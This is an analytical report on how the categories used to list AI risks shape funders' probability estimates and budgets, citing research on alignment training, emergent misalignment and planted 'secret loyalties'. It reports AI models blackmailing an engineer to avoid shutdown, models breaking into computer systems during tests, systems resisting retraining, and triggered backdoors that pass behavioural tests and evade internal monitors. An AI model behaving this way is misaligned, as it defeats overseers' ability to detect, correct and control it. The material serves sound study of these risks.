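| Aligned to | Can a malicious user direct it? | Can the developer's leaders direct it? | Can people correct a bad aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer | Within the developer's limits | Yes | Yes, if the developer wants to |
| Fixed principles, but it accepts retraining | Only with a jailbreak | Yes, by retraining it | Yes, by retraining it |
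| Fixed principles, and it resists retraining | Only with a jailbreak | With difficulty | With difficulty |

The reply works well against users but poorly against leaders. Only the option in the last row offers much protection from the people who control training, and choosing it means giving up the ability to fix a mistake. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AGI that wanted to resist misuse would probably succeed, given its abilities, but that a system that protects its own goals is also a standard ingredient of takeover scenarios. The tradeoff is then between systems that people can correct and systems that people can't corrupt, rather than between aligned and misaligned ones.

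Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then put them through the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could come out with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. "Alignment training" is therefore an incomplete label for a row in a funder's table, because the same procedure could deserve a positive or a negative entry for misuse depending on what the documents said.

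### How far the training carries over

The 60 per cent figure for misalignment was invented, and a real one would depend on whether training in some situations improves behaviour in others. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The team worked on a failure where models in fictional dilemmas did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

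| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, the examples in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. They look little like the test themselves, because the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour went back up to 19 per cent. In other experiments, documents about the constitution together with stories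 about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Training on close copies of the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, so it made misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A funder who took the 60 per cent figure from such a test would overstate the benefit.

Much of Claude's safety training consisted of chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries a jailbreak. Kutasov and colleagues kept those requests, varied the instructions around them and gave the model a list of software tools it didn't need. With these changes, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell faster, by a small but significant margin. Training the model to refuse malicious users thus helped a little against harm that no user had asked for, which gives some support to Ngo's view that work on misuse and work on misalignment overlap.

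Anthropic's later experience is less encouraging. In August 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier study, which found that only some training carries over and, by its own account, tested only a few scenarios.

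Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten alignment failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers. The ten failures include both deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which would fall under different headings in many lists. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, so the results provide little evidence on whether training against deception also helps against jailbreaks.

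Poor generalisation could easily reverse the verdict on the earlier example. Suppose the training cuts misalignment by 60 per cent in the half of the risk that resembles the training data and by 20 per cent in the other half. The average cut is 40 per cent, which is worth 0.12, and subtracting 0.10 for misuse leaves only 0.02. Poor generalisation might also make the rise in misuse smaller than 20 per cent. None of these experiments measured whether a better-aligned model is more dangerous in the hands of its owner, so there is much less evidence for the misuse figure than for the misalignment figure.

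### When both categories have one cause

Misuse and misalignment can also have a common cause inside a model, in which case a single safeguard might reduce both. The evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a safety-trained model that is trained further on insecure code may begin to give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored".

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that several kinds of narrow training data, including risky financial advice, made models broadly misaligned. They also trained models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted set caused more. The misalignment was uneven, and on some questions the models stayed almost harmless.

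Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show the connection with misuse most clearly, in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained two small open models on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance, written in the manner of an evil assistant. The models became malicious on other subjects too, and far easier to misuse. Prompts that appealed to the evil character extracted usable harmful instructions at most 1 per cent of the time before the training and 76 to 81 per cent of the time afterwards. Models trained to flatter their users, which seems much less sinister, complied about half the time.

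Researchers have also found signs of this connection inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature, meaning a pattern of activity that tends to stand for one idea, called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it pushes an ordinary model towards misalignment, and jailbreaks that tell a model to play a different character activate it strongly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), strengthening a feature that responds to jailbreak attempts made Google's Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after training on harmful data.

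A single internal feature probably doesn't control all misbehaviour. The three strongest features in an earlier Gemma model each produced a different kind of misbehaviour, and researchers found few such features in the Llama and Qwen models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that asking a model to be evil produces a different pattern of harmful answers from training it on harmful data. Su and colleagues call their evidence from model internals correlational. Zhang and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that further training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training. The categories would still share a cause under that explanation, because the same safety training was limiting both kinds of harm.

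Does this make safeguards on training data robust, or do two labels simply name one failure? Inside the model there may well be one failure. But it leads to two different harms, since a corrupted model may hurt people unasked and may also help a criminal who asks. A safeguard that prevents the corruption prevents some of each, and that is a fact about the safeguard which no relabelling can change. How large a fact it is depends on how much of each risk passes through corrupted models. If the fraction is m for misuse and n for misalignment, a safeguard that prevents a fraction d of the corruption removes

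d(0.5m + 0.3n)

of the total. With d = 0.5, m = 0.1 and n = 0.4, that comes to 0.085. The safeguard lowers misuse by 5 per cent and misalignment by 20 per cent, so at the worked example's threshold of 25 per cent it covers neither, despite helping with both. The low value for m is deliberate. A terrorist can jailbreak a model whose training data were perfectly clean, or retrain an open model on data of his own choosing, and the developer's safeguards don't reach him there.

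Filters that look for harmful content would also miss some of the dangerous data. The upvoted chemistry answers did damage, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) recounts a case in which training on outdated bird classifications unexpectedly shifted a model's identity. The same paper reports the objection to this line of research that nobody trains a real product on such narrow data, and that experimenters should mix in ordinary text. If so, n is smaller as well. Other defences act during training, and according to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* they can reduce the effect without hurting the model's performance on its task.

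### Secret loyalties

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss secret loyalties in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power with AI's help. An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to advance their own interests while it appears to serve everyone else. For example, an executive could arrange for a company's model to behave normally for years, then take orders only from him once the army and the civil service depend on it.

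The model is perfectly aligned with the executive, who is misusing it, but it pursues aims that no one else agreed to. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's terms, he is the only member of group A. The case counts as misalignment if "the developers" means the company, which didn't intend the model's aims, but not if it means the executive, who did. It doesn't fit Google DeepMind's definition of misuse, which covers users who act against the developer's intent.

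The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that hidden loyalties would be hard to find by testing. Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 malicious answers that followed a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 ordinary answers without it. When they combined the trigger with prompts that suited the hidden character, the models gave usable harmful instructions 44 to 95 per cent of the time. Without the trigger, the models refused harmful requests 92 to 97 per cent of the time, so they would have looked safe to a tester who didn't know it. The internal pattern for "evil" also stayed inactive until the trigger appeared, so a monitor that reads a model's internal activity would have to be running when that happened. It would also have to detect loyalty, which need not resemble evil.

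| Intervention | Loyalty planted by an employee | Loyalty planted on the chief executive's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Helps if the employee needs the ordinary model's assistance | Little use, since the executive can order a version that doesn't refuse |
| Further alignment training | Might remove the loyalty or leave it in place | The executive decides what it aims at |
| Tests of behaviour | Miss it unless someone finds the trigger | The same, and the company may choose the tests |
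| Monitoring internal activity in use | Might catch it | Might catch it if outsiders run the monitor |
| Two-person approval of changes to training | Obstructs it | Works only if the second person can say no |
| Protecting weights from theft | No use | No use |

Alignment training is the least effective measure against a planted loyalty, because the same training can also plant one, and better techniques would do so more reliably. The most effective measures control who can change a model and who can see the changes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly recommend that safety evaluations routinely consider misuse by designers, and that companies document how their training balances their own interests against those of users and the public.

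A list with separate entries for misuse and misalignment can undercount or double-count the benefit of these measures. Two-person approval gets no credit for stopping a coup if the people responsible for each entry leave the case to the other, and it gets credit twice if both count it. Suppose secret loyalties account for 5 per cent of all risk and two-person approval halves that. The rule then removes 2.5 per cent of all risk, but a funder who has entered the 5 per cent under both headings will calculate that it removes 5 per cent.

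## Experiments and surveys on how categories change judgments

The calculations so far have assumed that each scenario's share of the risk is the same whichever list it appears on. But people have to estimate those shares, and psychologists have found since the 1970s that people's estimates change with the list they are shown. The way the risks are divided may therefore affect the weighted reduction by changing the estimates used to calculate it.

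### Branches missing from a tree

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the ways a system can fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people's estimates change when branches are missing. Their tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and all other problems. Some people imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Others did the same with a tree that lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism.

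People who saw the full tree put 39 cases in those three branches and 8 under "all other problems". People who saw the tree without those branches should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems". They put only 14 there and assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

A funder who leaves a danger off a list therefore can't count on an entry for "other risks" to receive that danger's full share of the risk. Suppose the funder in the worked example replaces structural harm, which accounts for 20 per cent of the risk, with "other". If "other" kept only the same fraction of its proper share as in the car experiment, it would get about 6 per cent. If the remaining 14 points went to the four attack scenarios in proportion to their size, the weighted reduction for DNA synthesis screening would rise from 0.28 to 0.33,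 although screening would be no more effective.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the mistake: people may fail to think of causes they can't see, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That trust can be sensible, since someone who reads a company's list of catastrophic risks has some reason to think that its staff considered other risks and found them minor. But the staff may have left a risk out for another reason, such as having no way to measure it.

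### Unpacking a category

Splitting a category can also make it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students about causes of death in the United States. Some students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and their average was 58 per cent. Others judged the same deaths in three separate categories, heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and their averages of 22, 18 and 33 per cent added up to 73 per cent.

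Tversky and Koehler explain this by supposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

"Unpacking" a description, by naming the possibilities it contains, usually increases its support. Suppose someone compares misuse with misalignment, finds 5 units of support for each, and so gives each 50 per cent. If the question splits misalignment into systems that buy from suppliers and systems with their own facilities, the same person might find 4 units for the first and 3 for the second. Misalignment then has 7 of the 12 units and gets 58 per cent, though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

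People may take an experimenter's mention of cancer as a hint that cancer is common, so Tversky and Koehler ran a test in which the category could not be a hint. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

The effect also appears in medical diagnosis. *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey that compared ways of expressing probability, gave people three descriptions of patients. Each came with either a short list of diagnoses ending in "other" or a longer list that named some of the others. In all three cases, the estimates added up to more than 100 per cent, and the total was higher with the longer list. This also happened when people answered in words instead of numbers.

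Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probability judgments for them should add up to 100 per cent. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that, and proposed an extension of the theory.

A shorter description doesn't necessarily give a better answer. In the car experiment, the more detailed tree reminded people of real faults that the others overlooked. Someone who splits misalignment into several routes to disaster may likewise be correcting an earlier neglect of it. The problem for a funder is uneven splitting. A survey with five questions about misalignment and one about misuse will tend to make misalignment look larger, and vice versa.

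### The pull towards equal shares

Asking people for shares that must add up to 100 per cent prevents excessive totals but leaves another bias. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal share for each entry on the list, which they call partition dependence. They attribute this to people starting with the same probability for every entry, as the principle of indifference recommends, and then adjusting too little for what they know. They also showed that older explanations of the fault-tree mistake, such as forgotten causes and unclear branches, can't fully account for it.

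The wording of a question can change the probability people give to the same event. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" brings seven days to mind. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people gave Sunday a higher probability when asked the first question. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of that work with 603 Americans recruited online, about half of whom saw each wording.

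The strength of the pull can be estimated from their results. Let q be a person's underlying belief, n the number of entries on the list, k the number of those entries that the event covers, and λ the strength of the pull, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. A simple model of the person's answer is

p = (1 − λ)q + λk/n

If the two wordings leave q unchanged, λ is the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the two equal shares.

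| Question | Average, yes-or-no wording | Average, wording that suggests a list | Implied pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Sports, one outcome of seven | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.08 |
| Share prices, one company of 30 | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
| Weather, five days of seven | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.47 |
| Job offer, one candidate of ten | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.31 |

The question about five days is the most informative because the list-like wording should raise the answer there instead of lowering it, and it did. This rules out the explanation that such wording simply makes people more cautious. The difference for share prices was too small to distinguish from chance.

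These figures probably understate how much a printed list of categories affects answers. Even with the yes-or-no wording, a third of the people asked about Sunday gave an answer close to one in seven, so they had evidently thought of the seven days by themselves. A survey of AI risks usually prints its categories, so respondents are less likely to come up with their own.

A person's own answers can also put an upper bound on the pull. Since q can't be negative, λ is at most np when someone gives the answer p for one entry on a list of n. Snyder-Beattie gave civilian accidents 5 per cent of biological risk on a list of three kinds of attacker, so the pull on that answer was at most 0.15. The sceptical forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent can hardly have been pulled towards one half. Partition dependence matters mostly for middling estimates, and it can't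 explain hundredfold disagreements.

### Budgets

Categories affect how people allocate money more than how they judge probability. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020), people at Wesleyan University advised on how to divide the university's $42.6 million financial aid budget among students from six income brackets. Some saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above it, while others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The instructions allowed them to give any bracket nothing or the whole budget.

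| Study | Share for families up to $75,000, five brackets below that line | The same share, one bracket below it |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment by Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| Xing and colleagues, one list shown | 94.7% | 49.4% |
| Xing and colleagues, both lists shown | 93.0% | 51.7% |
| Exactly equal amounts for each bracket | 83.3% | 16.7% |

In the Wesleyan version with one list, the way the brackets were drawn changed where about $19 million went. People gave poorer families far more than an equal six-way split would have, but their allocations still depended heavily on the brackets.

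In the version that showed participants both lists, the last digit of their student number determined which list they used. They could see that the brackets were arbitrary, but the effect was about as large as before, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that openness will solve the problem. Strong opinions didn't reduce the effect much either. People at Wesleyan had been arguing about financial aid for years, and more than half of the participants received it, but recipients followed the brackets as closely as everyone else.

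A nested list can have the same effect as a split category. Xing and colleagues describe another experiment from 2005, in which people divided a donation among one international charity and four local ones. The international charity received 21 per cent on average when all five appeared side by side, and 55 per cent when the four local charities appeared under a single heading. Many lists of AI risks have headings and subheadings, so a risk's place in the list may affect its funding.

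A naive funder would have similar trouble with the lists that Google DeepMind has published. If the funder gave every heading the same amount, misuse would receive 25 per cent of the money under Shah and colleagues' four areas and 75 per cent under the four domains of the company's framework.

Companies seem to treat their own divisions this way. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, used archival data to show that firms lean towards investing equally in each business unit. Economists had blamed internal politics, in which weak divisions lobby headquarters for money that stronger ones could use better. The researchers therefore asked experienced managers to divide capital within an imaginary firm, where nobody could lobby them. The amounts still varied with how the firm was split into divisions and subdivisions.

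That doesn't settle why real firms behave as they do. Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes surveyed finance chiefs for *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* and also found a fairly even spread of capital, which they explain as a way of communicating credibly inside the firm. Both explanations could be true of the same company.

Spreading money evenly can also be reasonable for a funder. If the first million dollars in any area does much more good than the tenth, some money should go to every area. But this argument applies to whole areas of work, so it gives no reason to spend more on an area because a list splits it into three entries.

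Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) argue in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* that people have the same habit whether they are dividing belief, money or choices: they start near an even spread over the options they see.

### Replications, expertise and correction

The record of replications is good but not perfect. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in 2003. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the same result as "mixed". Both descriptions are defensible, because the study found the effect on most probability questions but not on a choice between two payments. In 2003, 23 per cent of people chose the riskier payment with the yes-or-no wording and 11 per cent with the other wording. In 2025, the figures were 21 and 24 per cent.

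Grouping has also affected choices less reliably in other studies. Fox, Ratner and Lieb reported that people spread their selections across bowls of sweets according to how the experimenters grouped the sweets. Xing and colleagues cite three failed attempts to replicate this, whereas Ding and Feldman mention a successful replication by their own group. In a study of imaginary patients, however, doctors and other primary care providers were less likely to choose aggressive treatments when the form grouped those treatments together. The list's categories might therefore affect a funder's preference between two grants less than they affect the funder's percentages, but the evidence doesn't allow much confidence either way.

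Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the subject, but they also found bias among leading experts in decision analysis, who know a great deal about probability. Knowledge of the particular question, rather than of probability, seems to protect people. That is discouraging for judgments about AI catastrophes, because even specialists have no past cases to learn from.

The bias seems to persist even when people get frequent feedback. Caltech reports a study of betting on horse races, where bettors had money at stake and learned the result within minutes. The study covered 6.3 million starts by racehorses between 1992 and 2001. Bettors overestimated long shots more when fewer horses were running, as they would if they leaned towards giving every horse an equal chance. The same study found the bias in laboratory experiments and in markets that included professional traders.

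The bias also persists when people give a range instead of a single number. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, ordinary people's lower and upper estimates depended on the list of categories.

The most promising remedy is to ask about the same risk on more than one list. Suppose an expert gives structural harm 29 per cent on a list of two categories and 20 per cent on a list of five. In the simple model, the pull is

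λ = (0.29 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.3

and the underlying belief is

q = (0.29 − 0.3 × 0.50) / 0.7 = 0.20

In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) developed a fuller version of this kind of correction for online questionnaires. Their model includes the effect of people's earlier answers on their later ones, a complication that a second list creates.

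The simple formula gives a rough corrected number for moderate answers but fails for extreme ones. Applied to the Wesleyan budgets, it gives a pull of 0.68 and an underlying wish to give poorer families 119 per cent of the money, which is impossible. Even without a formula, a large gap between the two answers would be a good reason for a funder not to rely on either.

### How much would this change the worked example?

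A pull towards equal shares makes the weighted reduction depend on the division, but only a strong pull changes the ranking. The next table shows the results if experts' beliefs matched the worked example's shares but their answers had a pull of 0.3 or 0.6. It assumes that the pull shifts only the categories' shares and that scenarios within each category keep their relative weights.

| Division | Screening, pull 0.3 | Alignment training, pull 0.3 | Screening, pull 0.6 | Alignment training, pull 0.6 |
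|---|---|---|---|---|
| By source | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| By adversary | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| By supply | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Every scenario separately | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

With no pull, screening scores 0.28 and alignment training 0.20. Screening stays ahead under every division at a pull of 0.3, which is within the range that Ding and Feldman's results imply. Alignment training overtakes it only when the pull passes 0.5 on the list of separate scenarios, 0.64 on the list by supply and 0.88 on the list by source. It never overtakes screening on the list by adversary. Respirators rank first in every case.

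A weighted total built from biased shares is still much steadier than a count of categories. The bias would matter more for interventions whose totals were close to begin with. It would also matter more for long lists, because every tiny risk on a list of 20 gets pulled towards an equal share of 5 per cent.

### Which futures to test in water planning

Water planners have run into a related problem that doesn't come from psychology. They often test a plan against many possible futures in a computer model, as in RAND's Robust Decision Making, without assigning probabilities to them. Someone still has to choose the futures, so the method is less neutral than it looks.

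Quinn and colleagues examined that choice in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020). They modelled part of the Colorado River basin, where hundreds of rights holders compete for limited water and older rights take priority. They built four sets of futures. One varied the river's recent behaviour evenly in all directions, one followed climate projections, one followed reconstructions of the distant past, and one covered the whole range of the other three. They then examined which users could cope with shortage and why.

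The ranking of users by robustness and the factors that mattered most both changed from one set of futures to another. Spreading futures evenly over a range gives each part of the range equal weight, and someone has to decide where the range ends. A planner who tests a thousand futures has therefore made the same kind of decision as a funder who writes down five categories, though the planner's decision is harder to see.

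The water planners have a working model of a river, so they can swap one set of futures for another and see how the results change. Most AI catastrophes have no such model, so the same check would have to rely on experts' judgments each time.

### What experts say about AI safeguards

In an early survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would work in four areas of risk. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Three measures stood out in all four areas: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed that each of these would work in each area,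 and more than 40 per cent included each in their preferred combination of measures.

These measures count as robust on that list because they help in many of its areas, and this is partly due to the measures themselves. An audit before release, for example, comes before a model could help a terrorist or discriminate against job applicants. The tendency to give categories equal shares isn't a problem here either, because people judge each area separately when they agree that a measure works, and those judgments don't have to add up to a fixed total.

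But all four areas sort risks by the kind of harm, and in each of them the typical case is a company that releases a model and is willing to be audited. Suppose the survey had sorted risks by who controls the model instead:

| Who controls the model | Outside audit before release | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| A company that cooperates with auditors | Helps | Help |
| A company whose leaders hide what they are doing | Helps only if auditors can demand access | Help only if staff can report safely |
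| A state weapons programme | Little use | Little use |
| Anyone who has downloaded an open model | Too late for that model | May warn others |

These entries are rough judgments, not survey results. Audits before release clearly help in one of the four categories on this list, compared with all four on the previous list.

A score of 60 per cent agreement is also a poor guide to how much risk a measure would remove. If 60 per cent of experts think an audit would remove a tenth of the risk in an area and the rest think it would remove none, the average estimate is 6 per cent. If only 30 per cent think another measure would work, but they expect it to remove half the risk and the rest expect nothing, the average is 15 per cent. The second measure would still look much worse in a survey of agreement.

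*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, covered risks but not interventions. It can show which categories in the taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository worry experts most, but not whether they would have been equally worried if the same risks had been grouped differently.

### Counting entries in the MIT repository

The MIT repository is the best place to see how many other headings are available. It contained 777 risks from 43 frameworks when it first appeared in 2024, and about two years later it contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. This growth mostly reflects how much people have been writing about AI risks.

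Besides sorting risks by consequence, the repository codes each by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system brings it about, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each code has a third value for "other", giving 27 combinations. Misuse roughly matches the risks coded as human and intentional. In the 2024 edition, 51 per cent of entries had an AI system as the cause and 34 per cent a human. The outcome was intended in 35 per cent and unintended in 37 per cent, and the risk arose after deployment in 65 per cent and before it in 10 per cent.

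These percentages are shares of entries, not of risk, and a danger that ten frameworks describe in slightly different words can appear ten times. If a funder used the percentages as weights, authors' habits would determine how much each danger counted, much as the brackets determined how Wesleyan's money was spent.

The codes are more useful as ready-made alternative lists. Someone who calls an intervention robust because it helps in most of the repository's domains can check whether it also helps with both human and AI causes, and with both intended and unintended harm. Monitoring users, for example, might reduce harm in many domains but do almost nothing about harm that AI systems cause on their own.

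### An experiment on AI risk experts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who work on AI risk change their estimates when the categories change. Evidence from other fields makes some effect likely, at least on mid-sized shares and on budgets, but gives little indication of how large it would be.

The design of the financial aid study would suit an experiment on AI risk. Experts would all read the same descriptions of nine scenarios, four of misuse, four of misalignment and one of structural harm. A random half would then get a list with four separate entries for misuse and one each for misalignment and structural harm. The other half would get four entries for misalignment and one each for misuse and structural harm. Everyone would divide 100 points of risk among the six entries, estimate how much of each entry's risk several interventions would remove, and divide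 an imaginary $100 million among those interventions.

If the list doesn't matter, both halves should give misuse the same total. If experts believe on average that misuse accounts for 50 per cent of the risk and the pull is 0.3, those with four misuse entries would give it 55 per cent and the others 40 per cent. If experts' answers typically vary by 25 points, about 45 people per list would usually be enough to detect this difference. Detecting a pull half as strong would take about 180 per list, or 360 in all, more than the 272 who took part in the 2026 survey.

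Two additions would make the result more useful. Some experts could see both lists and toss a coin to choose one, so they couldn't take the categories as a hint about what the organisers think. Everyone could also return after a few weeks, having forgotten most of their earlier numbers, and use the other list.

The budgets would be the most important measurement. Experts' percentages might shift by 15 points without changing their favourite intervention, as happened with screening and alignment training at a pull of 0.3. Funders could then worry less about which list a survey used. If the budgets shifted as they did at Wesleyan, funders would have good reason to run every such survey with at least two lists.
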